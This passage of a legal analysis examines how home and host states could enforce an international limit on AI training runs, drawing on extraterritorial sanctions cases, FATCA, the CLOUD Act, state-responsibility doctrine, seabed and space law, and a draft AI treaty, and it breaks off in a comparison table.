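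A training limit also needs fewer countries to comply. Sixteen parties without a single sanction is a poor record for a treaty, but a training limit depends mostly on the United States and China. The United States had the strongest record on bribery until its president changed course. China has criminalised foreign bribery since 2011 but had little or no enforcement in the 2022 ratings. That rating may underestimate what Beijing would do about AI, since it responded quickly and forcefully to the sale of Manus once it saw its own interests at stake. Neither country's record would justify relying on the home state alone.

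Anti-bribery law worked best when a second state could act after the first had refused. American prosecutors could punish BAE because it sold arms to the Pentagon and had made promises to the American government. If Washington let an American developer exceed the limit in Malaysia, the Malaysian authorities could still cut off the power if they were willing to risk their supply of American chips. They could not stop the same training run in Texas.

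## Whether other states accept control from abroad

A home state that wants to stop its own developer may have to give orders to companies in another country. The United States does much the same when it tells a Malaysian data centre which customers it may serve. Foreign governments have accepted some such orders and told local companies to ignore others.

### Sixty trailers for China

The American company Fruehauf owned two-thirds of Fruehauf-France, which made truck trailers. In late 1964 the subsidiary agreed to supply 60 trailers to the French truck maker Berliet, which planned to sell them to China. The United States banned nearly all trade with China at the time, so the Treasury ordered Fruehauf to make its subsidiary cancel the contract. Berliet refused to release Fruehauf-France and threatened to claim damages worth far more than the trailers.

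The subsidiary's French directors, a minority on the board, went to court. A judge put a temporary administrator in charge so that the company could deliver the trailers, and the Paris Court of Appeal upheld this decision in May 1965. The appeal court put the company's interests above those of its majority shareholder, noting that the damages could ruin Fruehauf-France and put more than 600 people out of work. The Treasury then accepted that the parent had lost control of its subsidiary and took no further action.

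This is a problem for the home-state view. The Treasury directed its order at the parent company, over which it clearly had jurisdiction. The model clause works the same way, so a host court could respond as the French court did.

A training run would be harder to rescue, though. An administrator could build trailers with the workers and parts already in the factory, but could hardly finish training a model after the parent had withdrawn its engineers and code. In the common example, the subsidiary also trains the model for its own parent, so no outside customer is waiting for it as Berliet was for the trailers. If the subsidiary had a joint-venture partner, or a customer that had paid for the finished model, either might sue.

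### The Siberian gas pipeline

A much larger dispute began in December 1981, after Poland's government imposed martial law. President Reagan banned American companies from supplying equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. European manufacturers were building turbines for it with rotors from General Electric, and some had already received them. In June 1982 Reagan therefore extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences.

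*Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit* (Perlow, 1983) cites an American estimate that about 13 licensees and 7 subsidiaries were affected. The new rules applied even to contracts signed before any of the sanctions existed. The French government formally ordered Dresser-France, the subsidiary of a Texan company, to finish and deliver its compressors. On 26 August French police watched the compressors go aboard a ship bound for the Soviet Union. That afternoon the US Commerce Department barred Dresser-France from all trade in American goods and technology.

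Reagan soon limited the penalties to oil and gas equipment. Officials feared that the broader version would badly damage John Brown, a struggling British turbine maker, and embarrass Margaret Thatcher, one of Reagan's closest allies. The commerce secretary still expected the penalties to cost each of four European companies between $75 million and $600 million in sales over three years. American companies stood to lose about $600 million. Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982, announcing that the Europeans had agreed to restrict credit to the Soviet bloc, but three hours later France denied being a party to any agreement.

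The Europeans had also made a legal case in the European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982), which relied on *Barcelona Traction* to argue that a subsidiary incorporated in Europe was European, whoever owned it. The *Comments* also argued that the United States could not regulate anyone abroad for holding American rotors or designs, because "Goods and technology do not have any nationality".

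The United States could reply that many European companies had promised in their licences to follow American export rules. The European Communities answered that a private contract can't give a state jurisdiction it lacks under international law, and that a company can't waive its own government's right to object. If that is correct, a Malaysian data centre's promise to Nvidia or to the Commerce Department doesn't stop Malaysia from protesting, though it may still give the company a good reason to obey.

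The European argument about security applies less well to today's chip rules. The European Communities pointed out that Reagan had used his foreign policy powers rather than his national security powers, which made it hard for him to invoke the protective principle. The United States justifies the November 2026 rule on national security grounds, and a model trained for military use would be a more direct threat than a gas pipeline.

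### The reasoning in *Sensor*

A Dutch court ruled on the pipeline sanctions while they were still in force. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, had agreed to sell geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, to a French company that would send them to the Soviet Union. Sensor then said the American embargo prevented delivery, and the buyer sued. On 17 September 1982 the district court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver or pay a daily penalty.

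In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), Dutch law governed the sales contract, but the judge accepted that a Dutch court may sometimes apply another state's rules if that state has a close enough connection to the contract. He therefore considered whether international law allowed the United States to regulate the sale.

To apply his reasoning to the common example, suppose the cloud provider owns its machines through a subsidiary incorporated in the host state. On day 58, the provider's home state orders that subsidiary to close the developer's account. The developer sues in the host state's courts to have it reopened.

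**Nationality.** Sensor was Dutch because it was incorporated in the Netherlands and managed from there. A 1956 treaty between the Netherlands and the United States also treated companies set up under Dutch law as Dutch. The cloud subsidiary is likewise a national of the host state, so the provider's state can't use nationality as a basis for jurisdiction over it.

**Protection.** The judge accepted that a state may act against conduct abroad that endangers its security or its creditworthiness, but he did not think this covered the embargo's foreign policy aims. The provider's state would have a better case if it could show that the model threatened its security. It could much more easily prove that the training run will exceed 10^26 FLOP, but that might not be enough.

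When a non-American company sold non-American goods to the Soviet Union, the sale had no direct and unlawful effect in the United States. Similarly, a training run may have no effect abroad until somebody uses or steals the model.

The geophones did not come from the United States, so the judgment offers little guidance on American chips. It is stronger authority against orders based on who owns a company than against orders based on what the company bought.

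The developer's claim would probably fail if the host state had joined the treaty, because the state's own law would prohibit the training run. If the state had not joined, its judges could follow *Sensor* and order the subsidiary to reopen the account.

Perlow tested the pipeline sanctions against a draft of the American Restatement, which would allow a state to regulate a foreign subsidiary only if doing so was reasonable. The draft listed several factors, including where the activity takes place, how widely other states accept the need for regulation, and whether the rule upsets justified expectations. He concluded that the sanctions failed this test. A limit agreed by many states would do better, even against a host outside the treaty, because it would show that the need for regulation was more widely accepted. Exempting rental contracts signed before the treaty would help further, since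 the limit would then upset fewer justified expectations.

### Laws against obeying foreign laws

A company can usually obey both the host's law and a stricter foreign limit by training a smaller model. It faces a real conflict only if the host forbids it to comply with the foreign limit, as blocking laws do.

The European Union adopted its blocking statute in 1996, in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids European companies to comply with the American laws it lists, even through a subsidiary. Companies can sue to recover losses those laws cause them. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests or the Union's.

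In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored its sanctions, and the EU added them to the list of foreign laws covered by its blocking statute. That November Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts with the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, without giving a reason. Telekom Deutschland's parent group made about half its revenue in the United States. Bank Melli sued, and a German court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the statute.

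In December 2021, the judges held in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* that the statute applies even if no American official has ordered the company to do anything, and that a customer can rely on it in court. A company may normally end a contract without explanation. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was complying with a listed law, it has to prove that it had another reason. If it can't, a court may declare the termination void, unless this would expose the company to disproportionate losses. When assessing those losses, the court should consider whether the company had asked the Commission for permission.

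The EU drew up the list in its blocking statute for sanctions on countries such as Cuba and Iran, and American chip rules aren't on it. A data centre in Finland can therefore turn away a Chinese developer to comply with the November rule without breaking the statute. If a home state outside Europe passed the model clause, a European subsidiary would have to disobey it only if the EU added it to the list.

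China issued its own blocking rules in January 2021, covering foreign laws that improperly stop Chinese citizens and companies from doing normal business with a third country. A Chinese company has 30 days to report such a restriction to the commerce ministry. The government can then issue an order forbidding compliance, though it issued none in the first four years. Companies can apply for an exemption from an order. A Chinese company that suffers a loss because someone else obeyed the foreign law can sue that person in China.

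The November rule resembles what these rules describe, because it keeps Chinese developers from renting computers in countries such as Malaysia. But the Malaysian provider has to comply with it, and an order from Beijing would have little legal force in Malaysia. China's 2021 law against foreign sanctions, which the government supplemented with detailed regulations in March 2025, reaches further. It lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out "discriminatory restrictive measures" against them. A provider with assets in China would have more reason to worry about such a lawsuit than one that operated only in Johor.

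China also makes it difficult to collect evidence. Its Data Security Law forbids anyone to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. If a Chinese developer kept its training logs in Beijing, a host state investigating the run might not get them.

### China's turn to control products

China has often condemned "long-arm jurisdiction", its term for American laws that apply abroad, but on 9 October 2025 it adopted similar rules of its own for exports of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets and in chipmaking equipment. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to ship certain products made outside China. The rules could cover a product if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of its value, whereas the usual American threshold is 25 per cent. Like the American direct product rule, they also covered goods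 made abroad with Chinese technology.

China's commerce ministry planned to decide case by case whether to allow exports used to make advanced chips or to develop AI with potential military uses. In principle, China could have used this power to influence who got the chips for a training run in Malaysia, even if an American company designed them and a Taiwanese one made them.

President Trump responded the next day by threatening an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. After he met Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October, China suspended the new rules, and the United States suspended a recent rule that had extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted companies. Neither government would accept from the other the kind of control it had claimed for itself.

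### Which order companies obey

The record after 2018 suggests that a blocking statute does little against the threat of losing the American market. According to the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE 2025), European companies left Iran because they feared losing access to the dollar and the American financial system. They left even though the EU still supported the nuclear agreement and nobody had found that Iran was violating it at the time. European governments set up a payment channel called INSTEX to keep legitimate trade going, but it completed only one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023.

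KSE reports that the threat of sanctions also immediately affected companies building Nord Stream 2, a later gas pipeline from Russia to Germany. The Swiss-based company Allseas stopped laying pipe in December 2019, within about a day of Trump signing the sanctions into law.

In 1982, Dresser-France delivered goods in defiance of American law after the French government ordered it to, with police at the port. The EU blocking statute prohibited thousands of companies from complying with American sanctions on Iran, but any of them could leave Iran and claim that the business no longer made sense. *Bank Melli* makes this excuse harder to use because a court can require the company to prove its reason for leaving, but the judgment came more than three years after most of the companies had left.

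*Secondary Sanctions* (Ruys and Ryngaert, 2020) describes how the United States makes foreign companies choose between trading with the targets of its sanctions and keeping access to the American market. Ruys and Ryngaert doubt that all of these sanctions are lawful, but their being unlawful would be little help to a company that expects to lose the American market. *The Cambridge Handbook of Secondary Sanctions and International Law* (Ruys, Ryngaert and Rodríguez Silvestre, 2025) attributes this power to a state's control of key points in the world's financial and technological networks. Nvidia's chips are such a point, and a data centre that loses access to them can't easily buy equally good ones elsewhere.

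A state's power to control activity abroad can weaken when the state uses it. Perlow recounts a story told by George Ball, a senior American diplomat of the 1960s. The United States had pressed West Germany to stop selling wide pipes to the Soviet Union. A year or two later, the Soviet ambassador thanked Ball because the ban had forced his country to build its own pipe factories.

### How foreign banks came to report on Americans

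The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) shows how a state can turn a disputed rule into an accepted one. Congress passed it in 2010 to find Americans who hid money abroad. It required foreign banks to identify their American customers and report their accounts to the US Internal Revenue Service. If a bank refused, anyone paying it dividends, interest and certain other income from the United States had to withhold 30 per cent of the payment.

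Banks in many countries could not comply without breaking local laws on data protection or bank secrecy. Their governments could have passed blocking laws, but in 2012 France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain agreed to work out another solution with the US Treasury.

Under the most common agreement, known as Model 1, the host state passes a law requiring its banks to report American customers to its own tax authority, which forwards the information to the United States. This removes the legal conflict because each bank is obeying its own government. In return, the United States treats banks in that country as compliant and doesn't apply the 30 per cent penalty. Under Model 2, which Switzerland and Japan chose, banks report directly to the Internal Revenue Service with the host government's permission.

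More than 100 governments have accepted such arrangements. These governments include Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, four of the five countries where the November rule requires a licence for advanced chips. Indonesia, the fifth, agreed in substance in 2014, as did China.

The United States promised many of its partners information about their residents' American accounts, but it sends less than it receives. For example, it usually doesn't report account balances. In 2014 the OECD published a common standard under which over 100 jurisdictions now exchange such information. The United States has not joined, although its law inspired the standard.

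A treaty on AI training could copy the Model 1 agreements under FATCA, the US law on foreign accounts. Cloud providers would report large customers to the host state, which would forward each report to the home state of the customer's ultimate parent company. Providers would not break local law by reporting, and the penalty could be loss of access to new chips instead of FATCA's 30 per cent withholding tax.

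FATCA also led some European banks to close Americans' accounts because they thought the paperwork cost more than the customers were worth. Cloud providers are unlikely to reject a $280 million order for that reason, but they might turn away smaller foreign developers if the reporting threshold were too low.

### Getting data from providers abroad

A home regulator may also need records from a provider in another country, and sending the request through foreign ministries could take longer than the training run. The United States faced a similar problem in a criminal investigation in 2013, when it obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 a federal appeals court agreed that the law did not cover data held abroad.

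Congress settled the question in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, before the Supreme Court had decided the case. The Act requires a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the data are stored. A foreign government could see this as another attempt to enforce American law on its territory. But the Act also allows the United States to make agreements with certain governments. Such an agreement removes the legal barriers that normally prevent a provider in one country from giving data directly to investigators in the other.

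Britain's agreement with the United States took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. Orders under the agreements must concern serious crime, and Britain may not use them to target Americans or anyone in the United States. In the first two years, Britain sent American providers more than 20,000 requests, while the United States sent British providers 63. Britain therefore had a strong practical reason to accept American orders on its own soil.

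Such an agreement doesn't settle every dispute. In early 2025 Britain reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to customers' encrypted backups, and American officials questioned whether the order was compatible with the agreement. That August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped the demand.

For a training limit, the agreement could be much narrower. A home regulator would ask the provider only for the customer's name, chip type and chip-hours, not for code or training data. In the common example, a provider could send this within a day of its 80 per cent warning on day 47, leaving more than a week to act. Host governments would probably want the same right. Malaysia may have few frontier developers, but it could use the right to ask an American or Chinese provider about a half-trained model arriving from abroad.

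### Answers to the rule of November 2026

China objected to the November rule within a day. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, according to Xinhua's report *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (蔺, 2026). The commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

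The commerce ministry warned of countermeasures but did not impose them immediately, and it said it hoped to settle the matter through consultation. The warning came days before a summit between Xi and Trump (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*), so both governments had reason to treat the rule as negotiable.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply, but he also asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how they applied to services for third parties. He said Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, according to AsiaOne. The next day, a deputy minister announced a review of chip shipments with help from customs and other agencies, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026).

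By 1 December Malaysia had ordered the operators of its 117 approved projects not to host or rent capacity to Megaspeed or six related companies on the American blacklist. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) also reports that Johari asked Washington for the names of companies importing Nvidia's chips, and told parliament that officials could not enforce the rules without them. Malaysia was therefore willing to use its own enforcement jurisdiction for an American rule, but depended on Washington to identify the importers.

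According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made in the country by American companies be exported only to the United States. He said Malaysia would not accept a rule preventing companies from China or elsewhere from investing in the country and making chips for their own markets. If China imposed a similar condition on its own companies, he said, that would be a matter for those companies.

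Anwar was talking about manufacturing chips rather than renting them, but his position is close to the nationality principle. On this view, the United States may set conditions for American companies in Malaysia and China may set them for Chinese ones, but neither may decide what the other's companies do there. Applied to training, this would let a home state impose a limit on its own developers in Johor. It would also disallow much of the November rule, which bars Malaysian data centres from serving Chinese customers without an American licence.

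Anwar's government is nevertheless telling those data centres to comply. Malaysia's semiconductor trade with the United States is worth RM233 billion, according to The News International, and Anwar said the country had "no other choice" if it wanted to develop its chip and electronics industries. This looks more like reluctant tolerance than agreement, and it could end if Chinese investment became more valuable to Malaysia or American chips became less valuable.

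Singapore has said it does not condone evasion of other countries' laws, and in 2025 it took part in the joint inspection of Megaspeed. Brazil may be less accommodating, because a Brazilian law has allowed the government since April 2025 to retaliate against other countries' unilateral trade measures.

### Conditions for acceptance

| Foreign rule | Host's consent | Reciprocity | Aim the host shares | Result |
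|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruehauf order, 1965 | No | No | No | A French court had the trailers delivered |
| Pipeline sanctions, 1982 | No | No | Partly | Governments resisted and Reagan lifted them |
| Iran sanctions, 2018 | No | No | Partly | The EU resisted, but most large companies obeyed |
| FATCA | Yes, by agreement | Partial | Yes | Host governments collect the reports |
| CLOUD Act agreements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Providers answer foreign orders directly |
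| November 2026 rule in Malaysia | Partial | No | Partly | The government helps, within limits |

The United States had a powerful market in all these cases, so market power can't explain why governments accepted some American rules and fought others. It better explains what companies did. In 1982, companies performed their contracts when their governments ordered them to. After 2018, when governments only forbade them to comply with American rules, most complied anyway to protect their American business.

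Every accepted case had both consent and a shared aim, so these six examples can't show which matters more. Reciprocity seems to help but isn't essential, since over 100 governments accepted FATCA even though they received less information than they gave.

Market power may still bring governments to negotiate. FATCA was a unilateral threat for two years before it became a set of agreements. Criddle cites William Dodge's argument that such unilateral laws encourage international negotiations in the long run, but is sceptical, observing that states typically extend their laws abroad only after their policies have failed to win international support. Both views are plausible here. Tax authorities everywhere already wanted to catch tax evaders, so the American threat pushed them towards a goal they shared, whereas France had no such interest in stopping the pipeline.

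A training treaty would provide the consent and the shared aim among its members, but it should also address the problem in *Fruehauf* and *Sensor*. Each member could promise not to punish a company for obeying another member's order to stop a training run above the limit, and not to let its own courts order the run to continue. The host state would give up very little, because its own law would already prohibit the run.

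When the host state is outside the treaty, the home state would be wise to give orders only to its own citizens and the parent company. Malaysia appears ready to tolerate this, and the parent can stop most training runs by withdrawing its engineers. The United States could go further by threatening to cut off the supply of chips to data centres, and many would probably obey. But the November rule lets American developers train models of any size in the same data centres, so China has no reason to consent to it, and Malaysia's only reason is its trade with the United States.

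## Whether the home state is itself responsible under international law

A state's right to regulate its companies abroad does not by itself oblige it to do so. In the common example, the home state may forbid the parent company to direct a run of 2×10^26 FLOP in the host state. If the run finishes anyway, the law of state responsibility determines whether the home state has broken the treaty.

The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) are the standard statement of the law of state responsibility. Governments never turned the articles into a treaty, but courts treat most of them as customary international law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. A complaining state could argue that the training run was the home state's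 act, or that the home state neglected a duty to prevent the run. The second argument is usually easier to prove.

### When a company's act counts as the state's

Attribution is the test for treating conduct as the state's own. The Commission's articles provide several grounds, of which these are the most relevant to a developer:

- Article 4 covers the state's organs, such as ministries, armies and courts.
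- Article 5 covers people and companies that exercise governmental authority under the state's law, such as a private firm running a prison.
- Article 8 covers anyone acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.
- Article 11 covers conduct that the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

A private company training a model to sell normally falls outside all of these. According to the Commission's commentary, even a state-owned company is separate from the state unless it exercises governmental authority or the state uses its ownership to direct the conduct in question. A state fund's shares in a Chinese developer would therefore not by themselves make the developer's training run an act of the Chinese state.

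The International Court of Justice set a demanding test for control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels and had helped choose their targets. The court still did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they happened. But the court held the United States responsible for its own help to the rebels.

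By that standard, a home state could subsidise a developer, give it data and buy the finished model without becoming responsible for the training run. If a defence ministry ordered a model and specified a run above the limit, Article 8 would probably apply, even if the computers were in Malaysia and a private subsidiary had rented them. Such an order becomes more plausible as governments work more closely with developers, but the evidence of it might be in a classified contract.

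A state can become responsible for private conduct by adopting it afterwards, but praising the conduct is not enough. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders approved the occupation and decided to continue it, and the ICJ treated the occupation from then on as Iran's own act. A home state would not adopt a training run by congratulating the developer on its new model, but it might by taking over the cluster and finishing the run itself.

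### A duty to make an effort

Many treaties require a state to make reasonable efforts to prevent harm by private companies, without making it answer for everything they do. Lawyers call this a duty of due diligence. A state that makes those efforts has met its obligation even if the harm occurs.

The leading case is *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010). Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina, and Argentina sued under a 1975 treaty protecting the river. The ICJ held that due diligence required a state to adopt suitable rules and exercise "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", including by monitoring private operators. It found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform a joint commission before authorising the mills. But Argentina hadn't proved that the mill in operation had polluted the river or that Uruguay had supervised it carelessly.

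Under a training treaty, a home state would therefore have to read the parent's weekly reports as well as pass the model clause. The judges also held that a state must assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that may cause significant harm across a border. A home state might similarly have to assess the risks of a very large training run before letting it start.

The mill belonged to Botnia, a Finnish company, but Argentina sued only Uruguay, where the mill stood. The judgment therefore directly supports a duty on the host state, but it supports a duty on the home state only by analogy.

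The ICJ returned to due diligence in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, which was only the fifth unanimous one in its history, according to the American Society of International Law. Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States' legal obligations* explains that states must protect the climate by regulating private companies as well as their own emissions, and that this duty comes from other sources of law as well as climate treaties. The judges set a stringent standard of diligence because the threat is so serious. Governments that believed a training run could cause a catastrophe would have trouble defending a lower standard for AI.

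The opinion gives less guidance on companies abroad. CWRRR's *The ICJ Says Climate Action is a Legal Duty for All Countries* quotes the judges as saying the Paris Agreement requires "domestic mitigation measures", which suggests measures at home. The customary duty covers activities within a state's jurisdiction or control, but the judges did not settle whether those include a foreign subsidiary's emissions.

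Without a treaty, customary international law is also a weak basis for limiting training. The duty to prevent cross-border harm developed mainly in environmental cases, where smoke or waste physically crossed a border. Training alone has no such effect. A government could argue that the risk is enough to require precautions, but it would have no agreed FLOP threshold to rely on.

### Duties that follow companies abroad

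Most states have been reluctant to accept a general duty to police their companies abroad. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, say that human rights law generally neither requires nor forbids a state to regulate the foreign activities of companies based there. In 2017 the UN committee on economic and social rights, whose comments carry weight but don't bind states, took the broader view that states must take reasonable steps to prevent abuses abroad by companies they can control.

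The judgment that best supports a state's duty to prevent harm abroad concerns genocide, a far graver matter than AI training. In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the ICJ found that Serbia had not controlled the Bosnian Serb forces who committed genocide at Srebrenica, so it did not attribute the killings to Serbia. But it found that Serbia had broken its own duty to prevent genocide, even though the killings took place outside its territory. That duty depended on how far Serbia could influence the people likely to commit them.

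A home state has a great deal of influence over a parent company in its capital. However, the judges stressed that they were interpreting the Genocide Convention, not stating a rule for every duty of prevention. If a treaty simply required states to "prevent" oversized runs, the home state could argue that it had to act only within its borders.

Fishing is a closer commercial comparison. In 2016, a tribunal held that China had failed to stop Chinese boats from harvesting giant clams and other endangered species on reefs in the South China Sea. The law of the sea required China to supervise ships flying its flag wherever they sailed. The boats were private, but Chinese government ships had escorted some of them, so China could not credibly claim that it didn't know about the harvesting. China refused to take part in the case and rejected the ruling.

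### Mining companies and their sponsors

The closest model for a home state's duty comes from deep-sea mining. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention allows companies to mine the seabed beyond national waters only if they have a contract from the International Seabed Authority and the sponsorship of a state. Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, wanted to sponsor a company but feared that an accident could cost more than the country could pay, so it persuaded the Authority to seek legal advice. A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) gave its unanimous opinion in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

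A company needs sponsorship from the state whose nationality it holds. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, it needs that state's sponsorship too. States can refuse, so each sponsor has chosen its role. Under a similar system, the subsidiary in the common example would need approval from the host state, where it is incorporated, and from the home state, whose national controls it, so neither state could later claim that it didn't know about the run.

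The convention requires a sponsoring state to "ensure" that the company follows the rules. ITLOS read this as a duty "to exercise best possible efforts", not a guarantee. It said treaties use the word when holding a state liable for every private violation would be unreasonable, but applying only the ordinary rule of attribution would make it responsible for too little.

The opinion is fairly specific about what those efforts involve:

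- The sponsor must have laws, regulations and administrative measures in force for as long as the company's contract lasts. These may include active supervision.
- It must be able to enforce the company's obligations in its own legal system.
- It must keep its measures under review, because new scientific knowledge can make old precautions inadequate.
- It must take more care with riskier activities, and may not ignore plausible signs of danger because the science is uncertain.

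A sponsor can't meet its duty just by signing a contract with the company. The judges pointed out that other states might be unable to read or rely on such a contract. A home state that depended on its developers' voluntary safety commitments would fail for the same reason.

Some duties apply to the sponsor directly, however well the company behaves, such as assisting the Authority and making sure that victims of pollution can seek compensation. A training treaty could similarly require each home state to report planned runs to an international body. A state that kept a run secret would then be in breach, no matter how hard it had tried to supervise the company.

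In the common example, whether the home state broke its duty would depend on what its law covered and on what its regulator knew and did. If the parent falsified its weekly totals and the regulator checked them against the provider's billing records but missed the fraud, the home state would probably have done enough. If the regulator received an accurate report on day 56 and did nothing before the run crossed the limit on day 59, the home state would have broken its duty. It would also have broken its duty if its law didn't cover runs abroad at all, whatever its regulator knew.

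ITLOS took a narrower view of liability, the duty to pay for damage. The sponsor pays only if its own failure helped cause the damage, and the claimant must prove the connection. If the sponsor did everything required and the company can't pay, the victims may receive nothing. The judges suggested that the Authority set up a trust fund for such cases. A fund could cover a limited accident involving an AI model, but not the irreversible harm that a training limit is mainly meant to prevent.

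Several lawyers and governments had asked whether poorer sponsoring states should face a lower standard. The judges said they should not, though they made some allowance for a state's capabilities in applying precautions. They feared that companies from rich countries would set up subsidiaries in poor ones to escape strict rules, and warned against sponsoring states "of convenience", a phrase that recalls flags of convenience in shipping. In AI, the obvious equivalents would be states that offered developers a local company, a certificate and very little supervision.

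The rule that the controlling state must sponsor a company should prevent this, but the Authority has not applied it strictly. Nauru became the sole sponsor of its company, although the parent was Canadian. In April 2025 that parent, The Metals Company, instead applied through an American subsidiary for American permits to mine the international seabed. The United States has never joined the convention, so the application resembles an AI developer's move to a state that has not joined a treaty on training.

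### Authorising and supervising activities in space

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty goes further than the seabed rules. It makes a state internationally responsible for its "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. Private activities also need "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. Article VI was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to admit companies.

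Many space lawyers conclude that if a private company breaches the Outer Space Treaty, its state has breached it too, however carefully the state supervised the company. Under a similar clause for AI, the home state would be responsible from day 59 even if the parent company had deceived it. The complaining state would only have to prove the size of the training run and the run's connection to the home state.

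This is easier to defend for frontier training than for most industries because a state has few large developers to watch, though governments may think it too harsh.

The main weakness of Article VI is that the treaty doesn't define "national activities" or the "appropriate" state. Governments have filled part of the gap with licensing laws that apply to their own companies abroad. Rocket Lab, a Californian company, launches rockets from New Zealand under licences from both the US and New Zealand governments. Home and host states can evidently supervise the same private activity without deciding which of them is solely responsible.

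Article VI would matter directly if developers trained models on computers in orbit, but a frontier run there is still a long way off. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 chip, and it later used the chip to train a very small language model. At 40 per cent of its maximum speed, that chip would take about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. The cluster in the common example would also need hundreds of times as much power as the International Space Station's solar panels supply.

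Orbiting computers would have no host state in the ordinary sense. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Article VI would require the satellite operator's state to authorise and supervise the operator's activities in space. It is less clear whether a foreign developer that rented the chips from an office on Earth would be carrying out an activity in space. Either way, the Outer Space Treaty sets no limit on AI training, so an AI treaty should state that its limit applies in orbit and that both the operator's state and the developer's state must enforce it.

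### A draft treaty on AI training

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has the most detailed treaty language on training so far. Under Article IV, each party must ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and must not permit any entity "within its jurisdiction" to conduct one. The limit for further training of existing models is 10^23 FLOP. Runs of 10^22 FLOP or more require an advance report that includes the code and data, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

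The 50,000 chips in the common example would pass these thresholds quickly, reaching 10^22 FLOP in about eight minutes and 10^24 in 14 hours. Weekly reports and even a fast exchange of diplomatic messages would be too slow to help, so a home state could show due diligence only by controlling runs before they began.

Article II defines twenty terms, but not "jurisdiction". The draft has no clause on a state's nationals abroad or on foreign subsidiaries. The home state in the example could therefore argue that the subsidiary, a company of the host state, conducted the run on computers in the host's territory, so only the host had to stop it.

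A complaining state could reply that Article I requires each party to prevent the development of superintelligence within its "borders and jurisdictions", so jurisdiction presumably means more than territory. The parent directing the run is within the home state's jurisdiction on any reading. Article II also treats unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, and Article I forbids parties to permit activities that materially advance towards it. I expect a court would find these arguments stronger, but a treaty this important should not depend on them.

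Scher and colleagues considered a similar problem for research. Article VIII forbids parties to assist prohibited research, including by funding, hosting or supervising it. In their commentary, they explain that this covers a company in one state whose employee in a second state operates chips in a third. But Article VIII would not cover a developer who exceeded the training limit using well-known methods, without doing any prohibited research. The drafters could close this gap by repeating Article VIII's list in Article IV.

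The agreement deals with non-parties more as buyers of chips than as hosts of rented ones. Article VI sets a presumption against selling AI chips to them. The commentary would let them rent chips located in member states under monitoring, but raises the possibility of banning this too. It doesn't discuss a member's company renting chips that a non-party already has. Article I requires members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures by other members against dangerous development in a non-party. This is much weaker than a duty to stop their own companies from taking part.

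The draft would also allow members to take "Protective Actions" against a non-party as a last resort, including cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence. Most states accept that right only against an actual or imminent armed attack, and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Members can agree, within the limits of the UN Charter, not to object to force against each other, but they can't waive the rights of a non-party.

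Under Article V, inspectors would also be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. A cluster in orbit could hardly meet that condition, which might be reason enough to forbid one.

### Four wordings compared

The table applies four possible duties to the common example, in which the home state is a party to the treaty. It assumes that the treaty requires reasonable efforts unless its wording is stricter.

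| Each party must prevent or supervise oversized runs | If the host has joined | If the host has not joined |
|---|---|---|
| On its territory | The host must stop the run. The home state has no duty. | No state has a duty. |
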